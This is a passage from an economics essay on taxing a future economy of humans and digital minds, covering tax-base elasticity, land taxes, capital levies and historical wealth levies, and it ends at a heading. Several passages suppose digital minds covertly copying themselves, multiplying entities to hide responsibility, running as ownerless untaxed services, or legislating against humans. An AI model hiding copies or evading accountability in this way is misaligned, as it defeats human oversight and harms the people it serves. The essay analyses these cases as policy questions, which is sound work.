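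Economists disagree about how much capital leaves in practice. Spencer Bastani, an economist quoted by Transformer, thinks that a large increase in capital taxes would need global coordination to stop capital from leaving. Bret Bogenschneider, a professor of accounting quoted in the same article, disagrees. He argues that high-tax countries already have a lot of economic activity and capital, and that companies that keep reinvesting have little taxable profit because they can deduct the cost.

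*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) shows that whether tax revenue falls when AI hardware moves abroad depends on what the state taxes. In one set of runs, the share of AI hardware located in the home country falls from 100 to 20 per cent. Revenue from a levy on the value of AI services used in the country stays at about 3.7 per cent of output, because the levy does not depend on where the servers are. Revenue from a tax on the hardware itself would shrink as the servers left. But the levy on services raises money only while the customers stay in the country. If most customers were digital, they could leave along with the servers, and the customers most likely to remain would be human.

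In other runs of the simulation, the supply of AI responds as the levy rises from zero to 40 per cent. Output falls to about 78 per cent of its untaxed level, and revenue is roughly 5 to 25 per cent lower than if supply were fixed. The base is therefore elastic enough to make a heavy tax costly, though the state still collects most of the revenue. These results come from a model, and the strength of the supply response is one of its assumptions.

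A world government would make the digital tax base less elastic because minds could no longer leave to avoid tax, but they could still make fewer copies or hide. Hanson warns that covert copying might happen even under a world government, perhaps with the help of cryptography.

### Owners who cannot move and assets that can

A human who will never emigrate may still own shares that she can sell within seconds. If her country taxes only shares in certain companies, she can buy others, so her attachment to her home does not make the tax base immobile. Her slow thinking does not make it immobile either, because she can pay a digital adviser to watch the tax law and trade for her.

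She can't avoid a residence-based tax on everything she owns this way, because she owes the same tax on the cash or whatever she buys with it. If she won't leave, she can reduce the bill only by saving less, spending or giving away what she has, or hiding it. Her immobility does matter for this kind of tax, if officials can find out what she owns.

If a tax applies to assets only when humans own them, humans can also avoid it by selling the assets to digital minds. Suppose the state charges 2 per cent a year on shares with human owners and nothing on the same shares with digital owners. Humans have a strong reason to sell, and digital minds are ready to buy, at close to the old price if humans own only a small part of the market. The companies carry on as before, but the tax base disappears. The state could stop this by also taxing whatever humans bought with the proceeds, which would turn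 the charge into a general tax on human wealth.

### Relabelling and hiding

Taxpayers can also avoid a tax without moving, by changing how their activity is classified. Economic Forces asks whether a tax on computing should cover a processor that trains a language model, one that renders a video game, and a phone that corrects spelling. Companies would escape a narrow definition by relabelling their work, and a broad definition would cover everything with a processor. A tax on income from work would have a similar problem, because someone who owns both a digital worker and its hardware could describe the worker's earnings as rent for the machine.

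Digital minds might be able to relabel themselves as well. Officials can count humans easily because each has one body. Arbel and colleagues describe an AI agent that starts seventeen copies of itself to fix a home internet connection, and ask whether these are one agent or eighteen. A group of copies would prefer to count as one mind if the law charged a fixed sum per mind, but as many if it gave each mind a tax-free allowance. Arbel and colleagues also warn that AIs could hide who was responsible for an action by adding to the number of entities involved, which is far easier than stealing a human identity.

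Some digital income might have no visible owner. Fagan's *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) gives the example of an algorithm that prepares simple tax returns, takes automatic payments and has lost any link to its owner. If nobody pays tax on its income, it can undercut identical services whose income is taxed. Customers who care only about price switch to the untaxed service, and the tax base shrinks even though few taxpayers have deliberately hidden anything. Fagan also cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who worries that people will program an AI to serve them, renounce ownership and enjoy the services tax-free.

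Digital minds probably have more ways to hide than humans do, but a hidden mind still uses electricity and hardware, and its hosts and customers may keep records. Humans have to eat and live somewhere, so they would find it harder to hide that they exist, though not necessarily what they own.

### What changes between a week and ten years

Hanson suggests that a typical digital office worker might run a thousand times faster than a human, which would give it about nineteen years of thinking time in a calendar week. It could study a new tax, redraft its contracts and sell its shares before most humans had read about the change. In the first week after a tax rise, humans would look like the inelastic base.

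Over ten years, it is less clear which group responds less to tax. In that time a human can move house, retrain, retire early or have fewer children. The digital economy's physical responses still take calendar time, however fast digital minds think. Hanson observes that space colonisation would seem slower to fast uploads, and the same would be true of building a power plant.

Korinek and Lockwood give an example of a tax base that looks unresponsive but still shrinks. In their model of an AI entity that owns all capital, the entity spends the same share of its resources on its own goals whatever the tax rate. Someone who looked only at this share would conclude that the entity does not respond to tax. But each year the tax takes capital that the entity would otherwise have reinvested. At a rate of 4 per cent a year, the capital stock is about a third smaller after ten years than it would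 have been without the tax, and less than half as large after twenty.

Even mineral deposits can look fixed when they are not. Korinek and Lockwood note that known rare earth deposits are fixed today, but companies may discover more if exploration is profitable.

The length of the long run also depends on who makes the law. Ten calendar years would feel like ten thousand to legislators who think a thousand times faster than humans. If they cared mainly about revenue within what felt like a normal planning period, they would set rates according to responses over days or weeks, when humans look least responsive. More patient legislators would find humans more elastic, and the efficiency case for taxing humans would be weaker if their response grew by more than the digital one.

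Such legislators would care less about how much people work if humans earned little. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, human wages first rise as computers become more productive, because machines complement human work, but can later fall as machines take over most jobs.

### Legislators choose part of the elasticity

The elasticity of a tax base depends partly on what the law taxes. If a tax covers wages but exempts fringe benefits, employers can avoid it by paying staff in benefits. Taxing both removes that option, so the base responds less. In a simple model where people divide their spending among many goods in fixed proportions, the compensated elasticity of the tax base equals the untaxed share of spending. The elasticity is 0.4 when the tax covers 60 per cent of spending and 0.1 when it covers 90 per cent, even though people's tastes are the same.

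Kopczuk (2003), in *Tax Bases, Tax Rates and the Elasticity of Reported Income*, found evidence from American tax reforms that the response of reported income to tax rates depended on which deductions the law allowed. He estimates that the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which cut rates and broadened the base, reduced the cost to the economy of collecting one more dollar of revenue by 2 cents. About half of the reduction came from broadening the base.

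Digital legislators would have many such choices, including requiring minds to settle their tax before they leave and making data centres report how much computing each customer buys. Arbel and colleagues propose a public register of AI-run companies, with digital credentials that customers could check in milliseconds and penalties for those who fail to check. Fagan suggests bounties for anyone who finds an ownerless AI and takes control of it. In the io9 interview, Hanson warns that businesses would use hidden copies to evade minimum wages, and that stopping them might take draconian enforcement. A heavy tax on copies would probably raise the same problem.

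The two-base example shows what enforcement might be worth. The best rates were 16 per cent for humans and 4 per cent for digital minds, with a total excess burden of 0.40. If reporting rules reduced the digital elasticity from 1 to 0.25, the same as for humans, the best rate would be 10 per cent for both groups and the excess burden would be 0.25. The legislature should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.15 for those rules, which is 0.75 per cent of the revenue of 20. The human tax bill would fall from 16 to 10.

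A legislature that treats today's elasticities as fixed might never discover this. When humans are taxed at 16 per cent and digital minds at 4 per cent, the tax on digital minds causes an excess burden of 0.08, so reducing their elasticity by a tenth saves 0.008. Under a uniform rate of 10 per cent, the same reduction saves 0.05, more than six times as much. Taxing digital minds lightly therefore weakens the case for enforcing their taxes, and weak enforcement keeps them responsive, which seems to justify taxing them lightly. Legislators who belong to the lightly taxed group would also have a personal reason not to examine the question closely.

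The example leaves out the harms of enforcement. A rule against leaving would harm minds that want to move for reasons unrelated to tax, and a system that tracks every copy would give the state great power. Legislators could also apply such rules to humans, for example by forbidding them to emigrate or move savings abroad. That would reduce the measured elasticity of the human base and make the tax look more efficient, even though humans would lose both the money taken in tax and the freedom to leave.

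The table gives likely responses to tax for different bases. These are judgements based on the arguments above, not measurements. They assume several competing jurisdictions and ordinary enforcement unless otherwise noted.

| Tax base | Response within weeks | Response over ten years | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge per human | Very low | Low, or high if uploading is cheap | Births and emigration change slowly |
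| Human wages | Low | Moderate | People can retrain or retire, but the base may be small |
| Particular shares owned by humans | High | High | Owners can sell without moving |
| All wealth of human residents, with good reporting | Low | Moderate | Owners can save less, give wealth away or emigrate |
| Charge per digital mind | Very high | Very high | Copies can stop, merge or run faster |
| Digital work, with free copying | Low to moderate | High | Wages barely cover the cost of new copies |
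| Digital work, with a binding limit on copies | Low | Low while wages stay above full cost | Part of the wage is rent |
| Existing data centres | Low | Moderate to high | Buildings stay, but owners can build the next ones elsewhere |
| Data centres under a world government | Low | Moderate | Owners cannot escape the tax but can invest less |
| Unimproved land, whoever owns it | Very low | Very low | Its supply is fixed |

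## Land as a base that cannot shrink or move

A tax on a plot of land does not make the plot smaller, and the owner cannot move the land abroad. Economists have therefore long favoured taxing its unimproved value, which is its worth with nothing built on it. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that a landowner often enjoys his rent "without any care or attention of his own", so a state could take part of it without discouraging any kind of work. A century later the American reformer Henry George, in *Progress and Poverty*, proposed that the state take nearly all land rent and abolish every other tax. Owners would keep their titles, their right to sell and a small percentage of the rent.

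Tideman and Mecherikunnel (2021) argue in *Optimal Taxation of Assets* that a properly run land tax is a lump-sum tax, because the amount due depends on the plot and not on anything its owner does. If the owner sells the plot, the new owner owes the same amount. The IFS concludes that, on efficiency grounds alone, a government can tax land at as high a rate as it likes.

Buildings differ from land because somebody has to produce them. Suppose investors require a 5 per cent return and a house costs 200,000 to build. Leaving repairs aside, they will build it if tenants pay at least 10,000 a year for the house itself, on top of the rent for the site. A 20 per cent tax on that 10,000 leaves 8,000, so nobody builds until a shortage of houses pushes the yearly payment up to 12,500. Most countries tax land and buildings together, and the economist William Vickrey, whom the IFS quotes, called this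 a combination of one of the best taxes and one of the worst. Britain taxes business premises but charges little or nothing on undeveloped land, which gives the owner of an empty building a reason to knock it down.

### Who bears the loss

Suppose a plot yields a rent of 5,000 a year for ever, and investors discount future income at 5 per cent a year. The plot's price is 5,000 divided by 0.05, or 100,000. The state then announces a permanent tax of 80 per cent on the rent. An owner would keep 1,000 a year, so buyers will pay only 20,000. Economists call this fall in price "capitalisation". The owner loses 80,000, which is the present value of the future tax payments of 4,000 a year.

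Someone who buys the plot the next day pays 20,000 and earns 1,000 a year after tax, the same 5 per cent return she could get elsewhere. She will pay 4,000 in tax every year, but the lower price has already compensated her. Whoever owned the plot on the day of the announcement bears the whole loss, including the tax due in a hundred years. If humans owned it that day and later sold it to digital minds, the tax records would show digital minds paying a tax whose cost had fallen on humans.

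Governments often tax the price of land and not its rent. Tideman and Mecherikunnel give the resulting price as

V = y/(t + ρ)

where y is the yearly rent, t is the yearly tax as a share of the price, and ρ is the discount rate. A tax of 20 per cent a year on the plot in the example gives a price of 5,000/0.25, or 20,000, so it is equivalent to taking 80 per cent of the rent. The IFS estimates that a tax of about 4 per cent a year on commercial land might replace Britain's tax on business premises. With a 5 per cent discount rate, that would take four ninths of the rent.

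These calculations don't depend on what kind of mind owns the plot, so a digital mind that owned an identical one would also lose 80,000. A tax only on human-owned plots would raise almost nothing, even though the supply of land is fixed, because humans would sell their plots to digital minds, here for close to 100,000 each. A tax only on human-owned shares would raise almost nothing for the same reason.

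A legislature could get around this by setting high rates on particular plots, whoever owns them. The IFS notes that each plot could in principle have a different rate without any loss of efficiency. A special rate for the districts where humans live would fall on the current owners of that land, who could not escape it by selling. But equal rates would be just as efficient, so the legislature would have no efficiency reason to single out those districts.

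### A uniform tax on unequal portfolios

Even a uniform land tax can take very different shares of different owners' wealth. In an invented example, humans hold wealth of 100, of which 60 is land, and digital minds hold 900, of which 90 is land. The legislature taxes all land rent at 80 per cent.

| | Wealth | Land | Loss from the tax | Share of wealth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100 | 60 | 48 | 48% |
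| Digital minds | 900 | 90 | 72 | 8% |

Digital minds bear 60 per cent of this tax, so the legislators could truthfully say that their own group pays most of it. Humans still lose six times as large a share of their wealth as digital minds do, because they own a tenth of all wealth but two fifths of the land.

How the state uses the money can widen or narrow the gap. If it uses the 120 to cut a tax on all wealth, humans get back 12 and digital minds get back 108, so the uniform land tax has moved a net 36 from humans to digital minds. If the state instead pays every person an equal sum, humans as a group gain only if they make up more than 40 per cent of the population, and every new digital copy reduces their share.

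There is some reason to expect humans to hold much of their wealth in land. According to the IFS, a home is usually its owner's most valuable asset. Shares are much more concentrated. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites US Gini coefficients of 0.75 for wealth as a whole and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies, on a scale from 0 (everyone owns the same amount) to 1 (one person owns everything). Many households that own anything substantial probably own a house and few shares. Humans also need physical space to live in, and if their wages disappeared, they might sell their shares to live on and sell their homes last. Digital minds would put much of their wealth into hardware.

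The tax would cost some humans much more than others. A rich shareholder with 5 per cent of her wealth in land would lose 4 per cent of her wealth, and a tenant who owned no land would lose nothing directly. A homeowner who had borrowed 60,000 against the plot worth 100,000 would lose all 40,000 of her own money when its value fell to 20,000, and would owe 40,000 more than the land was worth. Tideman and Mecherikunnel would treat the lender as a part-owner and charge it part of the tax.

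George met similar worries among small farmers and homestead owners, who thought a tax on land alone would fall too heavily on them. He attributed these worries to confused thinking. His plan would have abolished all their other taxes, but humans who earned almost nothing would gain little from the end of taxes on work.

Selling land before the tax arrived would help humans only if they saw the tax coming before the buyers did. To be no more exposed than digital minds, humans would have to sell 45 of their 60 in land and buy other assets with the money. Land would then make up 15 per cent of each group's wealth, and the tax would take 12 per cent from both. But the buyers would be digital minds, and some of them would sit in the legislature. If buyers thought there was an even chance of the tax, they would pay only 60,000 for the plot that used to cost 100,000, so a human who sold at that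 point would already have suffered half the loss. It is hard to imagine humans seeing the tax coming first when the buyers think much faster and may be drafting the law.

Humans might do better to spread their wealth more widely long before anyone proposes such a tax. A human who sold her plot for 100,000 and earned 5 per cent a year on the money could use that 5,000 to rent it back. She would then be safe from the land tax but would lose the protection against rising rents that comes with owning a home.

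### The fixed-factor result

Korinek and Lockwood argue in a January 2026 working paper that land taxes become more important as AI advances. They describe two stages. In the first, human labour loses most of its economic value, but humans still consume most of what the economy produces. Consumption taxes become the main source of revenue, and identifying and taxing rents becomes more worthwhile. In the second, autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing part of it for their own purposes, so the state has to tax their capital directly.

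The tax-setter in the model acts for humans throughout. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, was unsure whether humans would still control the tax system in the second stage, and asked why the AI would let them tax its owners. Digital legislators would be a different tax-setter, so it matters which of the model's results would still hold.

The result on land belongs to the first stage. Output comes from capital, K, which people can add to, and a fixed factor, F, which they cannot:

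Y = A × K^γ × F^(1−γ)

Here A is productivity and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each input contributes. People own different amounts of capital and of the fixed factor, and the government shares out its revenue equally. If it could tax consumption without limit, it could bring everyone's consumption as close to equal as it wished. Proposition 5 covers the more realistic case in which the tax on consumption has a ceiling. The best tax on the fixed factor then satisfies

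Cov(u′(cᵢ), fᵢ) = 0

u′(cᵢ) is the extra satisfaction person i would get from one more unit of consumption, which is higher for poorer people. fᵢ is the amount of the fixed factor she owns. The covariance is negative if people with a lot of land tend to be rich, and positive if they tend to be poor.

The condition comes from considering what happens when the government raises the tax slightly. Each person loses in proportion to her land and receives the same payment as everyone else, so people with more land than average lose on balance. If they are rich, their loss of satisfaction is smaller than the gain to others. The government should then keep raising the tax until owning more land is no longer associated with being better off, or until it has taken all the rent. The condition contains no elasticity because the quantity of land is the same at every tax rate.

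Korinek and Lockwood describe such taxes as a powerful way to redistribute when ownership is unequal. But the direction in which money should move depends on who owns the land. Suppose one human receives 6 a year in rent and one digital mind receives 2. Raising the tax by one percentage point collects another 0.06 from the human and 0.02 from the digital mind, and pays 0.04 back to each. The human ends up 0.02 worse off and the digital mind 0.02 better off. If the human is poorer, and an extra unit is worth twice as much to her, a government that gives both equal weight should cut the tax, while one that gives the human no weight should raise it as far as it can.

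Proposition 5 therefore supports a heavy tax on land owned by humans only if those owners are richer than average or legislators care less about them. Tideman and Mecherikunnel similarly think that replacing a yearly tax on capital with a tax on land would probably raise welfare, unless landowners' welfare weights were much greater than capital owners'.

Korinek and Lockwood also say that a government could tax the rents that AI systems earn in the second stage, from fixed factors or a lack of competition, at rates approaching 100 per cent without distorting investment. The same logic applies to a human's land, but a legislature that applied it consistently would start with many other assets, including Korinek and Lockwood's examples of radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites and datasets that nobody can replicate. Digital minds would probably own most of these.

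Suppose 180 of the digital minds' 900 consists of such assets. The land tax in the table raises 120. A tax of about 36 per cent on every kind of rent would raise the same amount, but humans would lose about 22 instead of 48. Since neither tax has any excess burden, a legislature could not justify taxing only land on grounds of efficiency.

### When a home site is worth more to a data centre

In their survey of proposed taxes, Growiec and colleagues say land is attractive to tax because data centres and factories need it and nobody can move it abroad. They also warn that a human economy and an AI economy on one finite planet might conflict over land, energy and minerals. In a society that respects property law, the first effect of that conflict on humans might be higher taxes.

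Suppose the plot under a human's home would rent for 5,000 a year as a site for housing but 30,000 as a site for a data centre. Officials assess land at its most valuable legal use, so an 80 per cent tax comes to 24,000 a year. The owner's savings bring in 15,000 a year. Before the tax, she could keep refusing to let the site for a data centre and live on that income. Now she cannot pay the tax without letting or selling the site, so she has to leave.

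Under standard theory, the tax makes her poorer but creates no excess burden. She owes the 24,000 whether she stays or goes, so staying still costs her 30,000 a year in forgone rent, as it did before the tax. Korinek and Lockwood's model has no way to count her departure as a loss in any case, because it includes land only as an input to production, not as a place where people live.

Some supporters of land taxes see this pressure as an advantage. George wanted land to go to whoever could get the most from it, and Tideman and Mecherikunnel favour taxing assets by value partly because it encourages owners who use them badly to pass them on. By that standard, a human who grows vegetables on land that would be worth more as a data centre is using it badly.

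The tax cuts the value of her site from 600,000 to 120,000, so she leaves with a fifth of what she could have had. The neighbours who remain also lose some of what made the place worth living in. Even under the standard theory, their loss ought to be counted, because the price she receives doesn't include it. If many households leave for the same reason, a human town could break up even though most of its residents would have paid something to keep it together.

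How often this happened would depend on planning law, which determines what land is worth. The IFS reports that in January 2009 a hectare of arable land in south-east England was worth £20,000 on average, while a hectare of residential building land was worth £2.5 million. If the law reserved the human's plot for housing, the assessed rent would be 5,000 and the tax 4,000. If the legislature then allowed data centres on the site, her tax would rise sixfold, although she had done nothing. Protecting her home through planning law would forgo 25,000 a year that the site could otherwise yield, and a legislature has to decide whether her staying is worth that much.

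The state could also let her postpone the tax and collect it, with interest, when she sells or dies. At this rate, her debt would grow by 24,000 a year before interest and exceed the site's 120,000 value in less than five years. Postponement could protect homeowners from a light land tax, but not from one that takes most of the rent.

### How much of the rent a state could take

Officials would have to value land separately from whatever stands on it. The IFS calls this the biggest practical obstacle, because in most areas people seldom sell bare land. A small mistake matters a lot when the tax is high. Suppose officials overestimate the 5,000 rent by 10 per cent and assess it at 5,500. An 80 per cent tax then takes 4,400 and leaves the owner 600 instead of 1,000, which reduces the price of her plot by 40 per cent.

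An 80 per cent tax on land rent exceeds the whole rent if assessors overestimate the rent by more than 25 per cent. With a 95 per cent tax, this happens if they overestimate it by just over 5 per cent. Tideman and Mecherikunnel point out that the owner then has an incentive to abandon the plot and disappear, so land goes to waste and the tax has an excess burden after all.

Digital minds could probably value land more accurately and more cheaply than today's officials, but the tax can be efficient even when valuations are wrong. The IFS notes that wrong valuations are unfair but not wasteful, as long as the tax bill stays below the rent. Assessments that consistently favoured sites with digital owners would therefore still pass a test of efficiency.

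If officials cannot separate land from capital at all, they may have to tax the returns on both at the same rate. Korinek and Lockwood find that the best common rate is higher than the best rate for capital alone, because the land in the tax base cannot shrink.

Some of what looks like land value is the result of investment. Suppose an owner can drain a field for 10,000 and raise its rent by 1,000 a year, a return of 10 per cent. If officials treat the extra rent as unimproved land value, an 80 per cent tax leaves her 200 a year, a return of 2 per cent, so she doesn't drain the field. The same problem would discourage people from reclaiming land from the sea, unless the law exempted what they had added.

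The supply of usable land is also somewhat elastic because owners have to apply for planning permission. The IFS doubts that a land tax would discourage many applications, given how much owners can gain. On its 2009 figures, turning a hectare of arable land into building land would still be worth about half a million pounds after an 80 per cent tax on the rent. A 99 per cent tax would leave about £25,000, which might not be enough to make applying worthwhile.

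Finding the best use for a site takes effort too. Smith thought that ordinary farm rent often owed something to the landlord's good management, and that a very heavy tax might discourage it. The effect depends on which rent officials tax. If they tax the rent a plot could earn, an owner who finds a better tenant keeps all the extra. If they tax the rent she actually receives at 95 per cent, raising it from 5,000 to 6,000 leaves her only 50 more a year, and she may not bother. The first method is clearly better, but it is hard to apply when a near-total tax has pushed land prices close to zero, because officials can then learn little from sales about what a site could earn. In a mathematical model of cities, *The dynamic of a tax on land value* (2025) likewise finds that the tax encourages productive investment only up to a critical level.

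Even a perfectly run land tax might not raise enough to fund a government. George believed that land values in every civilised country could pay for the whole of government. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources, including land, earn less than 5 per cent of all income, a share that has stayed fairly flat. It could rise if data centres competed for sites, and some land income may be counted as income from buildings. Taxes in the United States come to about 25 per cent of national output. At today's shares, a tax that took all land rent would raise at most a fifth of that amount.

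## One-time levies on wealth already saved

A legislature that wanted more from humans than a land tax could raise would look next at their savings. Someone who has saved 400,000 over thirty years cannot go back and spend it instead. If the state unexpectedly imposes a one-time tax of a fifth on what she owned last December, she owes 80,000 no matter what she does now. Economists call this a capital levy. O'Donovan (2021), in *One-off wealth taxes*, explains that an unexpected levy does not change incentives to work, save and invest, provided people believe the government won't repeat it. Existing wealth therefore looks as inelastic as land, and the inverse-elasticity rule would put the whole tax on it.

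People could avoid a yearly tax on human-owned shares by selling their shares to digital minds, but they could not avoid a one-time levy this way, because the levy is based on what they owned on a date that has already passed.

A yearly tax on the income from savings works differently, because it changes decisions people have yet to make. Part of that income is the normal return, which people need in order to save at all. Suppose savings earn 5 per cent a year and the state takes two fifths of that, leaving 3 per cent. To have a given sum in thirty years, a saver must now put aside 78 per cent more than she would without the tax, and to have it in sixty years, more than three times as much. The tax makes spending in the distant future very expensive compared with spending today, so people save less.

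### The case for a zero tax on capital

In the mid-1980s the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd separately found that the best tax on capital is zero once an economy has settled into a steady state. In Judd's main model, capitalists live off their wealth, workers spend everything they earn, and the government taxes capital and gives the money to workers. Even a government that cares only about workers should eventually stop taxing capital, because capitalists who pay the tax accumulate less, and workers with less equipment earn lower wages.

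Humans living off their savings would be in much the same position as Judd's capitalists. His result therefore seems to imply that even legislators who cared nothing for humans would eventually leave their savings untaxed.

The promise never covered wealth that exists at the start. Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, explain that Chamley and Judd both capped the tax rate to prevent the government from expropriating the initial capital. Both also left out consumption taxes, which can have the same effect.

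Straub and Werning then show that the long-run result can fail in the same models that produced it. The outcome depends largely on the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people shift spending from one year to another when the return on saving changes. If it is below one, people who expect a higher tax in the distant future save more now, because they expect to be poorer. A government that cares only about workers can exploit this by announcing taxes that rise over time. Capitalists build up extra capital in advance, which raises wages and revenue for many years before the high taxes shrink the stock. In Judd's model the best tax then rises towards a positive limit, which is 100 per cent of wealth if the government has no spending to pay for.

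With an elasticity above one, the tax falls to zero, but it may take centuries to drop below 1 per cent of wealth a year. In Chamley's model, the tax can stay at its ceiling for ever if the elasticity is below one and the government has enough debt. Sanchirico (2020) concludes in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High* that Judd implicitly assumed one response of saving to taxation when another was equally plausible.

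The zero result still holds in some versions. Straub and Werning accept that if the ceiling applies only in the first period and people have certain standard preferences, the tax is zero after the second period. But by then the government has already taken as much as the ceiling allows from people who were wealthy at the start, so the result would do little to protect humans who already have savings.

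### How a consumption tax reaches old savings

A legislature can tax existing wealth without ever mentioning it. Korinek and Lockwood prove, as their Lemma 1, that a constant tax on consumption is equivalent to a constant tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on the capital people hold at the start. If the consumption tax is τ, measured as a share of the price before tax, the equivalent rate on both wages and initial capital is

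τ/(1 + τ)

A consumption tax of 25 per cent is equivalent to a one-time levy of 20 per cent on wealth already saved. A human with 400,000 in savings and no wages can buy goods worth 320,000 before tax, the same as if the state took 80,000 and left her spending untaxed. The two are still equivalent if she first invests for a year at 5 per cent. Her 400,000 becomes 420,000, which buys goods worth 336,000, and the 320,000 left after a levy would also grow to 336,000. Unlike a tax on investment returns, the consumption tax does not penalise people for spending later.

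This is the basis of Korinek and Lockwood's Proposition 1. Under the proposition, any system that taxes the normal return to capital can be replaced with one that does not, leaving some people better off and nobody worse off. The government abolishes the tax on capital income, raises the tax on consumption, and adjusts the tax on wages so that an extra hour of work buys as many goods as before. Revenue stays the same, and the tax system no longer distorts saving.

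The model assumes that everyone lives forever and is equally patient. This matters for humans who live off savings. Someone who plans to spend her 400,000 over the next few years would have paid little tax on future returns, so she gains little when that tax ends. She has no wages, so a lower wage tax doesn't help her, but she pays the higher consumption tax on everything she buys. With warning, she could stock up before the tax took effect, but she could hardly store all the food she will need.

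Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge in a footnote that an unexpected rise in a consumption tax is an implicit levy on existing wealth. Like much of the literature, they leave direct levies on initial capital out of their analysis, because such levies can be criticised as expropriation and a government that can impose one may want to do so again. Their lemma implies, however, that the two taxes have the same effect on a human who has saved and no longer works. Digital legislators could keep a promise never to tax human savings directly and still halve what those savings would buy by introducing a consumption tax of 100 per cent.

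In Korinek and Lockwood's economy without labour, there are no wages to tax, so a consumption tax is purely a levy on initial capital. If the law caps that tax, the best policy also taxes the normal return. Their planner accepts some loss of saving to redistribute more from people who started with more capital to people who started with less. Legislators who did not want to redistribute to the poor would not have that reason to tax the normal return.

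### Why savers doubt that a levy will be the last

After a government imposes one levy, the remaining wealth is just as unresponsive to taxation as before. Kydland and Prescott (1977) studied this kind of problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They called a policy "consistent" if, in every period, the government makes the best choice given what people have already done and expects to choose the same way later. They showed that such a policy can be worse than one fixed in advance, even when the government wants what its citizens want.

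One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once houses are there, it is best to protect them with dams. People know this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for the dams.

Savings create the same problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) sets it out in a simple model related to Fischer (1980), in *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government*. People save in one period and work in the next, and the government needs a fixed sum from taxes on capital income and wages. If it has to commit to both rates before people save, the best rates satisfy

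capital elasticity × c/(1 − c) = labour elasticity × w/(1 − w)

where c is the tax rate on capital income and w the rate on wages. With elasticities of 1 for capital and 0.25 for labour, for example, a wage tax of 40 per cent goes with a capital tax of about 14 per cent.

If the government can choose tax rates again after people have saved, the capital elasticity is zero by then. Under the same rule, it would take all the capital income before taxing wages. People foresee this and save nothing, so the government has to raise everything from wages at a higher rate. Everyone is worse off than if the government had been unable to revise its rates. Digital legislators who cared about humans as much as about themselves would face the same temptation, because it doesn't depend on ill will.

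The mere possibility of a levy can discourage saving. Suppose savers earn a 5 per cent return and think there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a levy that takes half their wealth. They would have only about a 35 per cent chance of avoiding a levy for ten years. The expected cost is 5 per cent of their wealth a year, which cancels the return. If they put the yearly chance at 1 per cent, the expected cost is 0.5 per cent of their wealth, or a tenth of the return. So a levy that raised the perceived chance of another from 1 to 10 per cent would discourage later saving about as much as raising a tax on the return from 10 to 100 per cent.

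Keen (2013), writing for the International Monetary Fund, thinks the damage would spread to the rest of the tax system. A government that can impose a surprise levy might also suddenly stop letting businesses deduct the depreciation of past investments, and investors would have to allow for that risk too.

O'Donovan is less pessimistic. He argues that if a government imposes a levy to pay for a war, savers have little reason to expect another in ordinary times. Some may even think further taxes have become less likely because the state now has the money it needs. He also notes that voters often dislike wealth taxes. Iceland and Ireland both extended temporary wealth taxes after the global financial crisis, but a backlash followed and the taxes soon expired. Humans outnumbered by digital voters could not count on such a backlash, especially if the tax spared digital minds.

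### What past levies raised

Governments have tried capital levies mainly after wars. In a 1989 survey, the economist Barry Eichengreen found only one clear success, in Japan after the Second World War. That levy fell mainly on the richest 2 or 3 per cent of the population and raised more than 10 per cent of national income in the year of collection. Eichengreen thought it worked because the country was under occupation, so ordinary democratic politics could not block the levy and later Japanese governments were not blamed for it.

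The levies after the First World War went badly. Wealth left Germany and Austria, Hungary quickly repealed its levy after landowners and farmers resisted, and Czechoslovakia collected about half of what it expected. Keen attributes the poor record to long public debates, which gave people time to move their money abroad.

O'Donovan objects that Eichengreen's survey left out the European levies after 1945, many of which raised much more. The three levies below had very different results. The yields are estimates from a 1959 survey, given as a share of national income in each levy's first year.

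| Country | Date for measuring wealth | Date of the law | Rate | Time to pay | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | June 1945 | August 1945 | 3–20% | 4 years | 4.7% |
| Austria | January 1948 | July 1948 | 1.5% a year | 8–22 years | 3.4% |
| West Germany | June 1948 | August 1952 | 50% | 30 years | 71.4% |

All three laws measured wealth on a date that had already passed, so moving money after the announcement did not reduce the bill. West Germany took half of people's taxable wealth but gave them thirty years to pay. Before interest, that was less than 2 per cent of the original wealth a year, so many could pay without selling everything at once. O'Donovan warns that the yields are uncertain, partly because inflation often made the payments worth much less by the time they were made. War had also destroyed or redistributed so much property that a levy could seem fair when it might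 not in peacetime.

Savers who expected a second levy were sometimes right. Italy imposed a levy after the First World War and another in 1937 to pay for rearmament. Finland imposed levies in 1941 and 1945.

A digital legislature would find it much easier to surprise humans with a levy. It could value every human's property and pass the levy in an afternoon, leaving no time for the kind of public debates that let European savers escape such levies.

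People try to protect themselves from levies, as happened before a recent vote in California. Proposition 40 would have taken 5 per cent, once, from the wealth of anyone worth more than $1 billion who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote. The Hoover Institution's *PROP 40*, which criticises the measure, counts at least six billionaires who publicly left between the filing of the proposal and that date, and estimates that they held close to 30 per cent of the wealth it would have taxed. Supporters replied that those 77 days were too short to change legal residence. The California Budget & Policy Center, in *Billionaire Tax Explained*, expected the question to end up in court. The Hoover Institution also points out that two thirds of the legislature could have amended any part of the measure, including the promise to charge the tax only once.

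According to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), 52 per cent of voters rejected the levy. In the same election they narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets and which legislators cannot override. Such a ban commits the government in advance, as Kydland and Prescott's argument implies it should. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that billionaires gave $159 million to the campaign for the ban. Another ballot measure could still undo it, and supporters of the levy have hinted that they will try again in 2028. A similar ban would protect humans governed by a digital majority only as long as that majority chose to keep it, unless repeal also required human consent.

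### Whether the fear of levies protects humans

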